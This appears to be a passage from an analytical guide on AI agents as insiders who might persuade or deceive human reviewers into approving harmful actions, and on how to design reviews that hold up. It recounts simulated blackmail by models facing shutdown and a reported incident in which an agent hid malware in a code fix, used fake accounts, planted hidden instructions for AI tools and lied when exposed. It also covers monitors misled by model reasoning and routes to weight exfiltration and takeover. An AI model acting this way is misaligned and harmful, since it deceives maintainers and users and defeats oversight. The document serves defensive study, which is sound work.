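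Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who had signed up for paid online research. They had no professional duty to check what they read, no company records to consult and no colleague to ask. If they were wrong, they lost little or nothing. Reviewers differ from them in some ways that make reviewers harder to persuade and in others that make them easier to persuade.

The most important protection is that a reviewer can check the AI's claims. The quiz rules stopped participants from looking up answers, but a manager reviewing a payment can phone the supplier, whose answer won't depend on what the AI has claimed.

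A manager can also refuse a request after losing the argument. A survey participant who has run out of objections has little reason not to change her rating, but a manager can say that the rules require a phone call and end the discussion. The manager may also have to justify an approval afterwards, and having to justify decisions helped the experienced auditors in Gujarat but not the inexperienced ones.

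Other parts of a reviewer's job make her easier to persuade. Many participants already had opinions about British policy, but a manager seldom has one about a supplier's account number, so the AI usually has no existing opinion to overcome. The reviewer also has other requests waiting. If each of 37 claims took two minutes to check, she would spend 74 minutes on a single transfer. She would do better to find the one claim that matters, but a long, well-organised explanation can make it harder to find.

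Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages can be unusually effective between people who know each other. An AI that out-argues an unfamiliar debater might therefore still lose to a colleague whom the manager has trusted for years. But after a year of good work, the manager would know the agent too, and that familiarity could make the agent more persuasive.

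It is also hard to work out from a change of opinion how many more requests a reviewer would approve. Suppose that a manager approves any request she is at least 90% sure is genuine, and that an AI's arguments raise her confidence by 14 points, the size of its average effect on political opinions. She would then approve any request that she was already at least 76% sure of, but still reject one that she was 50% sure of. A human debater who raised her confidence by 8 points would get her to approve any request that started at 82% or more, so the AI's advantage would matter only for requests that started between 76% and 82%. Real managers would not all be swayed by the same amount, and confidence that a request is genuine is not the same as agreement with a policy. But the example shows why even a large advantage over human persuaders might change few decisions, unless many harmful requests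 fall within that narrow range.

### What people think they are talking to

A reviewer usually knows that an AI agent made the request, while Hackenburg and colleagues neither told participants what they were talking to nor asked what they thought it was. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, the communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) complain that most studies treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude and ignore how people understand the system trying to persuade them. Some people may think it draws on all human knowledge, and others that it repeats whatever a company wants.

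They base this partly on transcripts from an earlier study, in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some of the people who resisted treated the chatbot as naive. One told it that it interpreted everything "as sunshine and rainbows", and another thought it believed anything someone wrote down. These people were rejecting the chatbot as a judge of evidence more than they were weighing the quality of its arguments.

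The criticism does not undermine the average effects, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned participants to persuaders at random, which should have spread people with different ideas about AI fairly evenly between the groups. They also measured more than short-term attitudes, with a follow-up months later and a donation experiment. But Wardle and colleagues give a good reason not to apply those averages to reviewers. An accounts manager who has seen an agent misread invoices may think of it as a careless junior, while one who has never caught a mistake may think of it as an expert. The same explanation could persuade the second manager but not the first.

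Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants challenged its answers, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, then used a wider mixture of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. It did not change its recommendation, though a sycophantic model might have been expected to.

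One of the researchers told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That claim goes well beyond the evidence Walsh reports, which is about what GPT-4 wrote. He gives no figure for how often its arguments led consultants to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. The company was also invented, so nobody stood to lose an investment.

The main gap in the evidence on AI persuasion is that none of these studies measures how often an AI's arguments get professional reviewers to approve something harmful in their own work. Researchers could measure this with a seeded test in which an agent argues for some of the planted bad requests and submits others without comment. The difference between the two pass rates would be the effect of persuasion. That effect might be small where reviewers barely check requests. In Anthropic's seeded test, which used no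 special argument, so few people refused the dangerous command that persuasion could have raised the pass rate by at most 13.6 percentage points.

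## Examine the cases where AI agents tried to influence people

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told an AI to change people's minds. A misaligned AI would have to try this without being told to, and AI agents have done so in a few recorded cases. They relied more on threats, pressure and lies than on argument.

### Blackmail in invented companies

The best-known cases are simulated. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's 2025 report on insider threats, describes tests in which 16 models from several developers had access to email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from separate emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

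Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. Its researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and put information about the affair where a model would find it. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but the rates are not estimates of how often one would do so in a real company.

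Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, because an executive who gives in knows what he is agreeing to and would refuse if he could. A high blackmail rate is therefore no evidence that a model is persuasive. The executive was also fictional, so the experiment measured how often models made the threat, not how often a person would have yielded to it.

Outside of testing, an agent put milder pressure on a real reviewer. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes what happened after a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month, rejected an agent's code. The agent published an article attacking him personally, which he saw as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He did not know who owned the agent when he wrote his account, but its operator later came forward. He describes the agent as acting autonomously,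 though the target of such an article cannot easily tell how much the operator told it to do.

### The attempt on a software project

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had tried to deceive real reviewers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs of seven models in late July. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

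Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the security company Socket, the agent searched the public internet for words from the test's fictional setting. By coincidence, it found a real software project whose developers had no connection with AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the project's next update, and that changing the project's code would let it into the network. So it submitted a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside.

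A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and urged them to accept the fix and release it. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project. AISI could not establish whether the maintainers opened the files the agent sent them.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In AISI's view, it was trying persistently to finish a difficult task, and some of the methods it found involved deceiving people. The agent was misaligned in the limited sense that, while pursuing the goal AISI had given it, it adopted an aim nobody intended, which was to get malicious code into a stranger's software. If an ordinary assignment can lead to this, we can reason about AI insiders without assuming they have secret ambitions.

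### How a student caught it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Reuters (2026) that more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships, so he was looking for software projects to contribute to on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. He said he came across the agent's change to a network-scanning program called myNetwork and warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware.

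The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, to agree and press the maintainer to accept the change. An illustration from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it planned to delay the second comment by a few minutes so that it would look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

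Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". A confident denial and one apparent witness were therefore enough to raise some doubt, even in someone who had already recognised the malware.

He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code instead of trying to decide who seemed more honest, and its answer confirmed his suspicions. Gooding's summary of AISI's technical report adds that the user who warned the maintainer had tested the code in an isolated container, a sealed-off environment on a computer. The test briefly gave the agent control inside the container, but the agent did not get out or obtain any passwords. The same test on an ordinary computer could have made Demir a victim.

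Demir could reasonably ask Claude for a second opinion, even though the agent ran on a model from the same company, because the agent did not control what Claude told him. But the material an AI tool reads can influence it, and the agent had left hidden instructions for such tools. A tool that followed them might have helped the attack. Running the code in isolation gave Demir better evidence because it showed what the code did.

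After it was exposed, the agent edited its earlier posts and presented the malicious code as an accident. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also claimed to have fixed the mistake while replacing the code with a new malicious version. The maintainer eventually agreed with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons".

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* gives Demir much of the credit, while AISI's summary emphasises the maintainer who refused the code. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether they would have found the malware without the warning.

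Demir was shocked to learn that he had been arguing with an AI. He had assumed it was human "because it was clearly lying to me". Reviewers who also assume that an AI would not lie to them may be less suspicious of an agent than of a colleague.

### How close the attempt came

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the incident "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". That is a fair description of what was new for AI, but the tactics were old. Somebody probably invented users to pressure the maintainer of xz Utils too, and any fraudster could write a false denial and have a supposed witness back it up.

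The agent also lacked an insider's main advantage. Unlike Jia Tan, it was a stranger with a new account and asked a maintainer to trust it within hours, so it had no reputation that would make people defer to it and no time to build rapport. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that an agent would also fail after preparing a company's payments correctly for a year.

We can learn little from a single refusal about how often reviewers let such changes through. Reviewers who let through half of them would have a 50% chance of refusing this one, and even those who let through 95% would refuse one in twenty. The refusal counts somewhat against the strong reading, under which almost nobody would resist, but it is compatible with nearly every version of the weak reading.

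AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It gives no figure, but Demir's story makes this believable. He found the change by chance while improving his CV, and he might have apologised and moved on when two people contradicted him. But the maintainer might have caught the malware without him, or another user might have complained the next day.

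In a separate test, Anthropic reports, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Nobody had to approve the upload, so the model did not have to persuade anyone. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Two incidents can't establish a general rule, but the model did more damage here than in the incident where a maintainer could refuse.

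### How the test encouraged the behaviour

AISI had removed several of the usual restraints. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and given the agents open access to the internet without telling them which uses were forbidden. AISI also wasn't monitoring the runs closely enough to stop an action before it happened. It noticed the agents' behavior only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

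The instructions for the two most serious Mythos 5 runs also mistakenly ruled out the route into the network that AISI had meant the agents to use. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters started attacking real targets.

The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because AISI says some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Companies also give agents unclear or contradictory instructions, and Gooding points out that software agents regularly have to piece their instructions together from several sources that may conflict. However, a company would normally leave the filters on, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

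### What the agent treated as real

AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably the real website. Yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone, or asked it about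 the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition was much more effective than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion, but it was not completely reliable.

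When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human developers who use such assistants keep these files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the model was biased towards conclusions that let it finish its task.

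They are careful about this explanation because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model. Most of their evidence also comes from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. After its own incidents, Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

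Anthropic also found that a model's false justifications can mislead automated reviewers. The monitoring systems it tested, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. The control staff at Société Générale made a similar mistake when they accepted Kerviel's explanations of his own trades.

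Other monitors did better. Anthropic says its newer systems, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI case immediately. In both cases, Anthropic was assessing its own tools and already knew what they had to catch.

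### Whether other models do the same

Anthropic replayed the AISI run from a point shortly before the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). So the original attack was not a fluke, at least once the model had reached that point.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had to solve a security challenge and could attack someone outside the challenge, such as the maintainer of an unrelated software project. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

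| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
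| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried at least once, so the problem is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic. The other two, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, scored 0%. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because the model might behave worse if an attack were easier.

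Anthropic's newer models may have low rates because Anthropic trained them to behave better, or because they have become better at recognising tests of their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might act differently if it thought they were real.

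These percentages measure how often a model tries to attack, which is relevant to whether AI systems pursue unintended goals. They don't measure how often an attack gets past a reviewer, because an AI simulated the responses to the models' actions and no human decided whether to accept the code.

### The search for more cases

After the incident, AISI began checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by August, according to iTnews, which does not report what the scan found.

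Anthropic has described a much larger search, in which it scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. It then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, including the PyPI attack, and no others of similar severity. Claude did not try to hide evidence of its actions in any of the four. According to Gooding, AISI considers the deception of people the biggest difference between its own incident and those Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed.

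Finding four cases in 481 million transcripts suggests that serious attempts to deceive outsiders have been rare so far. But this rate isn't useful, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach anyone outside. A search for internet access would also miss an agent that stayed offline and misled its own user about a payment or a piece of code, which is closer to what an AI insider would do.

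AISI and Anthropic worked closely together on their analyses of the July incident, although each published its own. Both have an interest in how people judge the incident, because Anthropic built the model and AISI designed the test. When AISI published its analysis in October, it was sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

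## Work out how much persuasion the risk argument needs

Writers who warn that AI could take power from humans disagree about how persuasive it would have to be. Some describe abilities that no human has ever had. Others think a talented human's abilities would be enough, and in one famous scenario the AI only has to persuade a gullible stranger. It matters what each writer claims, because an objection to superhuman persuasion doesn't apply to a scenario that doesn't require it.

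### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a well-known version of the exceptional claim. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he imagines an AI whose lead over an average human would be more like a human's lead over a beetle or a worm than a scientific genius's lead over other people. Such an AI would have six "superpowers", among them hacking, technology research and social manipulation. By social manipulation he means skill in modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and persuading them with rhetoric. An AI could use this skill to recruit human helpers, talk governments into a course of action, or persuade its "gatekeepers", the people who keep it on an isolated computer, to let it out.

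According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. AI models have beaten champion debaters by about six points on a hundred-point scale of agreement, which is superhuman persuasion but falls far short of a superpower.

Bostrom bases his conclusion on a general argument, not on studies of persuasion. He reasons that an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire any other skill it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. The same doubt applies to persuasion, because a cleverer speaker may find better arguments and still face a listener who does not trust him.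 In an example from Bostrom's own book, Ronald Reagan made an apparently generous offer at the 1986 Reykjavík summit to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev took it for a ruse and it went nowhere. Bostrom tells the story to explain why rival countries find it hard to collaborate, but it also shows that a good offer can fail when the listener distrusts the person making it.

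Even in Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI does not always need superhuman persuasion. While it prepares, it hides its progress from its programmers and pretends to be cooperative and docile. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it either persuades the gatekeepers to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. Once online, it could act in the physical world by hacking into robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to help it, or making money to pay for what it needs.

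Bostrom retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, to illustrate how an AI might get physical help. The AI has designed a dangerous technology and needs a person to receive vials by post and mix them. It could pay or blackmail this person, or fool them with a story. Bostrom observes that finding a gullible internet user and persuading them to follow simple instructions takes skills that are "on display every day all over the world". The AI needs superhuman ability to design the technology, but not to recruit a helper.

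We can learn little about trained reviewers from that helper, because the AI can search the whole internet for someone unusually trusting, whereas an insider usually has to get past whoever the company has assigned. But the company has already given the insider access. An agent with an account on the payment system doesn't have to persuade gatekeepers to release it, as Bostrom's AI might have had to.

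### A little better than people

Some writers who take the danger seriously think slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough. They point out that Napoleon and Lenin took control of countries with only human abilities. An AI could support several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. It might not need a large following at first if it could win over the head of an AI company.

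One objection is that societies resist bids for power. Rivals notice them, and people learn to recognise a trick after someone has used it on them. The historical examples, like the famous frauds, are also a biased sample, because we remember the few who succeeded and not the many who failed. Supporters of the argument reply that an AI could fail often and keep trying, and repeated attempts would indeed help it. But Napoleon and Lenin also needed wars, crises and large numbers of people who wanted what they offered. Their careers show that human persuasion can be part of a route to enormous power, but not that persuasion alone would get an AI there.

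In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider AI company employees who work with their company's own model, a case much closer to that of a reviewer. They expect attempts to manipulate these employees to succeed unless companies prepare for them. Their reasons are that models already persuade about as well as people in some settings, become more persuasive as they get larger and never tire, while the employees work under competitive pressure on matters that are hard to check. However, they thought the models of July 2025 were unlikely to be capable of advanced attacks.

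Dassanayake and colleagues define manipulation broadly, to include argument, incentives such as bribes and threats, and deception, whether by lying or by leaving things out. Some people use "superhuman persuasion" in a similarly broad sense, which covers blackmail, bribery and fraud as well as talk. Others take it to mean that an AI could make them agree with anything just by talking to them, which sounds absurd. This explains part of the dispute about whether such persuasion is possible, because the two groups can argue at length without disagreeing about what an AI could get an employee to do.

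Their list leaves out the reviewer who approves requests without looking at them. That is reasonable, because the list covers what an AI might do, and approving without thought is something the reviewer does. But the omission causes trouble for their proposal that a company could defend its use of a model by showing that the model is unable to manipulate people. As an example of a standard, they mention 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test. Even if the model never succeeded, meeting that standard would take about 4,600 trials per test, and they say that realistic tests need human participants. A model could pass every test and still get a harmful payment past a manager who approves everything it sends her. They also offer a better option, which is to show that the company's safeguards would stop an attack even by a capable model.

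### Doubts about persuasion

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace questions several steps in the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. As she outlines it, people build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals, most of those goals are bad for humans, and the systems gain control of the future. Persuasion comes up when she asks whether the systems would gain control, but it is not a separate premise in her version.

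One of her doubts is about what she calls headroom, the gap between how well people do a task and the best possible performance. An AI can greatly surpass people only where that gap is large, and in noughts and crosses, for example, it is not. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but says this is not obvious. If there is little, she suggests, people may be hardly more manipulable than they are today. Better advertisements would soon meet better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers. The debating experiments have since shown some room above the best humans in text conversations with strangers, but we can't tell from a six-point lead how much more there is.

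Grace also argues that intelligence is only one source of power, along with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. She describes a possible future in which AI systems are "very persuasive speakers" but own nothing, cannot vote and are distrusted everywhere. Some people are tempted to hand them power because the AIs claim to be an oppressed minority. Humans still stay in control, mainly because people widely understand what the AIs are after.

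Dassanayake and colleagues imagine the same appeal having more success. An employee might come to believe that the model can suffer and deserves its freedom, and then help it in good faith. The two stories differ mostly in what the listener knows. Everyone in Grace's story understands that the AIs want power, whereas the employee has worked with a helpful system and has no such warning. A manager reading a routine payment request is more like the employee, because she has no particular reason to think about the agent's motives.

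Grace adds that people have good reason not to give AI systems work that requires trust, because nobody can yet verify what the systems value. This is sound advice, but many companies have already given agents access to code, email and payments. Her point weakens the insider argument only for organisations that act on it.

Other critics of takeover scenarios doubt that an AI could inspire the loyalty that great political leaders have commanded. Napoleon had a physical presence and a record of victories, and an AI communicating through text or video has neither. If it used a human as its public face, it would depend on that person's loyalty. These critics also ask how an AI would learn to manage people, which developers cannot easily teach by trial and error. Defenders answer that models were trained on a vast amount of human writing and talk to millions of users. In the experiments on political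 persuasion, training on past conversations did make a small model more persuasive, which supports the defenders on that point. But shifting a stranger's opinion about a policy for a few weeks takes far less influence than commanding an army.

These difficulties are serious for a plan that requires an AI to lead a movement, but they hardly affect one that only requires a manager to approve a single transfer. The manager doesn't need to be loyal to the AI and may soon forget the request.

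### A model of the pass rate

A small model, with all invented numbers, can illustrate how much persuasion would add to an insider's chances.

Suppose an insider submits a harmful action for approval. Let *v* be the chance that independent verification, such as a call to the supplier, catches it. If verification does not catch the action, the reviewer has only the insider's account to rely on, and *s* is the chance that she accepts it. Then

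pass rate = (1 − *v*) × *s*.

| Chance that verification catches the action (*v*) | Pass rate for an ordinary insider (*s* = 0.6) | Pass rate for a perfect persuader (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Replacing an ordinary insider with a perfect persuader, whom no reviewer doubts, raises the pass rate by two-thirds in either row. Improving verification from 0.50 to 0.95 cuts the pass rate by nine-tenths in either column. A perfect persuader facing good verification gets 5% of harmful actions through, compared with 30% for an ordinary insider facing poor verification. A company with *v* at 0.50 could cancel the whole advantage of perfect persuasion by raising *v* to 0.70.

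Grace's question about headroom has a definite answer in this model, because *s* cannot exceed 1. If reviewers already accept most of what they hear, even a perfect persuader has little to gain. But if sceptical reviewers accepted only 5% of harmful actions on the insider's word, perfect persuasion would multiply the pass rate by 20, more than the improvement in verification could offset. With these values of *v*, verification has the larger effect only if *s* starts above 0.1.

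So the result depends on how sceptical real reviewers are. An overall pass rate cannot exceed *s*, so any measured pass rate gives a minimum for *s*. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, *s* was at least 0.864, so even a perfect persuader could have added little. For Rank and Jacobson's nurses, most of whom refused to give the overdose, *s* could have been as low as 0.11. Persuasion matters most against people like these nurses, but their knowledge of the drug and access to colleagues also made a false story easier to check, so such people may be harder to win over by persuasion alone.

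### When persuasion stops the check

The model treats *v* as something the insider cannot change, but the reviewer often decides whether to check. An insider who talks the reviewer out of checking lowers *v*. For a perfect persuader, a fall in *v* from 0.95 to 0.50 raises the pass rate tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.50, which is far more than persuasion achieves by making the account more believable.

Lowering *v* need not take many skipped checks. If a phone call to the supplier exposes 95% of harmful transfers and the manager always makes the call, *v* is 0.95. If the insider persuades her to skip 47% of the calls, *v* falls to about 0.50, even though the calls she still makes are as effective as before.

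Stopping a check also seems to take less skill than defending a lie during one. A manager who skips a call may feel she is only saving time, without having decided that anything suspicious is true. Kerviel's explanations worked partly by giving the control staff a reason to close a query.

Superhuman persuasion would therefore add most where reviewers are free to skip a check but normally refuse to, because a more persuasive insider might succeed with them where an ordinary one would fail. Ordinary tactics are enough if reviewers skip checks readily, and if nobody at the company has the power to waive a check, the insider has nobody to persuade. People who think the argument needs superhuman persuasion should be able to point to checks that reviewers could skip but normally don't. There are probably many, since a lot of office rules depend on someone being willing to insist on them.

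Averages can also make a review look better than it is. Suppose half of a company's requests are large payments with a *v* of 0.9 and an *s* of 0.3, and the other half are routine requests with a *v* of 0.1 and an *s* of 0.9. On average *v* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, so the formula gives a pass rate of 30%. But the pass rate is 3% for large payments and 81% for routine requests, so if harmful requests are split evenly between the two, 42% get through. An insider who hides its harmful requests among the routine ones gets 81% of them through. To do this, it needs to know which requests people really check, which an agent may learn in its normal work.

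### A second reviewer

Many companies require two people to approve an important action. If each approves 30% of harmful actions and they judge independently, both approve only 9% of them (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09).

Suppose instead that the second reviewer copies the first 80% of the time and judges independently only in the remaining 20%. The pass rate is then

0.30 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.258,

or about 26%. The company is paying for two reviewers, but the second stops only 14% of the harmful actions that the first approved, instead of 70%. The insider has not had to persuade the second reviewer of anything, because she relies on her colleague.

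Two reviewers can also fail together without copying each other. If both read the same forged letter, each may reason carefully and still reach the same wrong answer. The 9% figure holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and adding people does not guarantee that. Kerviel's assistant, for example, gave the control staff Kerviel's answer.

### Would ordinary controls be enough?

Ordinary controls may be enough to protect a review that ordinary tactics can defeat. Banks and auditors have long dealt with dishonest insiders, and they know to confirm transactions with third parties, split duties between people and make traders take holidays. The pass-rate model gives this reply some support, because a call to the supplier raises *v* in the same way whether a clerk or an AI prepared the transfer.

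The weak reading of the AI insider argument assumes only that some harmful actions get past some reviewers. It is easier to believe than the strong reading, but anyone who defends it has to accept that it gives less reason to think disaster is hard to avoid. No human review could be relied on to hold against Bostrom's superpower, whereas an insider with ordinary tactics is dangerous only to the extent that an organisation's reviews are poor, and organisations can improve them.

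Grace also argues that we should compare an advanced AI with humans who have advanced tools, not with unaided humans. This favours the defenders of ordinary controls. A manager could use software to check every payment request against the company's records, which she would never have time to do herself. The software would have to examine the records rather than the agent's account of them, since written reasoning has misled some of Anthropic's automated monitors too.

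Still, the controls have worked poorly in some of the places that relied on them, including Société Générale, where staff mostly followed the procedures. Fear of prison also helps such controls work on clerks, but it may not restrain an AI agent. An agent can also produce far more work than its reviewers can read. If a company keeps the same rules while each reviewer's workload grows tenfold, *v* will probably fall.

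How much failure an organisation can tolerate also depends on how much harm a failure would do. A company might accept that 3% of false expense claims get through, because stopping the rest would cost more than it saved. The tolerable failure rate is much lower for the theft of a powerful AI model. As an example target for an AI developer, Dassanayake and colleagues give a chance of no more than one in a million per year that a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

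With a pass rate of 0.03, a developer that relied only on review would meet this target only if the model made an attempt less than once in 30,000 years. For a perfect persuader, with a pass rate of 0.05, the limit would be once in 50,000 years. No developer could promise either, so the difference between the two pass rates hardly matters here. The developer would need several safeguards that do not fail together, or strong evidence that the model would not try. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods of getting such evidence largely insufficient.

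The reply is therefore convincing for losses that companies already tolerate, provided they keep up the checks as the work increases. It is much weaker for a harm that must almost never happen, because ordinary controls were not designed to be that reliable, even against humans.

### What an approval releases

Other critics accept that an AI can fool a reviewer but ask why that would be a catastrophe, since people fool reviewers every day without causing one. This is a fair objection to any version of the argument that ends with the reviewer's approval. Its defenders have to explain what the approval allows to happen and whether anyone can undo it.

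The harm from one wrong approval varies widely. If a manager approves a false refund, the company loses the refund. If a developer approves a bad change to a program, colleagues can remove it, though it may do some damage first. Even the xz Utils backdoor was discovered before it had spread widely. A copy of a model's weights on someone else's computer is worse in this respect, because the AI company cannot take it back.

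Dassanayake and colleagues try to fill in the later steps. In their scenario, a manipulated employee helps a model copy its weights out of the company. The model then runs without oversight, spreads to other computers, collects resources and uses them to cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also describe a slower route, in which a model keeps suggesting to staff that the safety tests are excessive and that competitors are catching up, until the company relaxes its safeguards.

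They present these as things that could happen, but the whole series may still be very unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pass rate is 0.30 and each of three later steps has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. An attempt then has a 3 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. Perfect persuasion would raise that to 5 in 10,000, while giving just one of the later steps an even chance would raise it to 15 in 10,000. With numbers like these, two people who disagree about the risk should probably spend their time on what happens after the approval.

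In Bostrom's scenario, those later steps are nearly certain to succeed because the AI has already invented a technology that can carry them out. He therefore says that "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough. Doubting that an AI could invent such a technology is a good reason to reject the scenario. But if an AI could invent it, evidence that the AI is mediocre at persuasion is not very reassuring.

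Grace argues that what an AI can achieve depends heavily on what society allows it to do, such as own property, trade or hold a position of power. The same is true inside a company. An agent that may propose payments of up to £10,000 needs a hundred approvals to take £1 million, while an agent with no limit needs one.

But a hundred approvals may not be much protection if they all look alike and the same manager gives them. Each time staff at Société Générale closed a small query about Kerviel, they could easily have reversed the decision that day, but only if somebody had noticed it was a mistake.

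## Build and test a review that does not rest on resisting persuasion

Société Générale needed a review that worked even when its staff believed Kerviel. A company can build one by asking which approvals could do serious harm, where the evidence for each comes from, who decides, and how often the decision is wrong. Banks and security services have followed most of these steps for decades, often out of habit. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security rest on limited evidence. But a large field experiment supports one group of measures, and a company can test the others on itself.

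### List the approvals that could do serious harm

Careful checking takes time, so a company has to choose which requests to check carefully. Suppose a finance team approves 1,000 requests a week and a careful check takes 20 minutes. Checking all of them would take 333 hours a week, the work of about nine people. If only 15 of the requests could do serious harm, checking those would take five hours.

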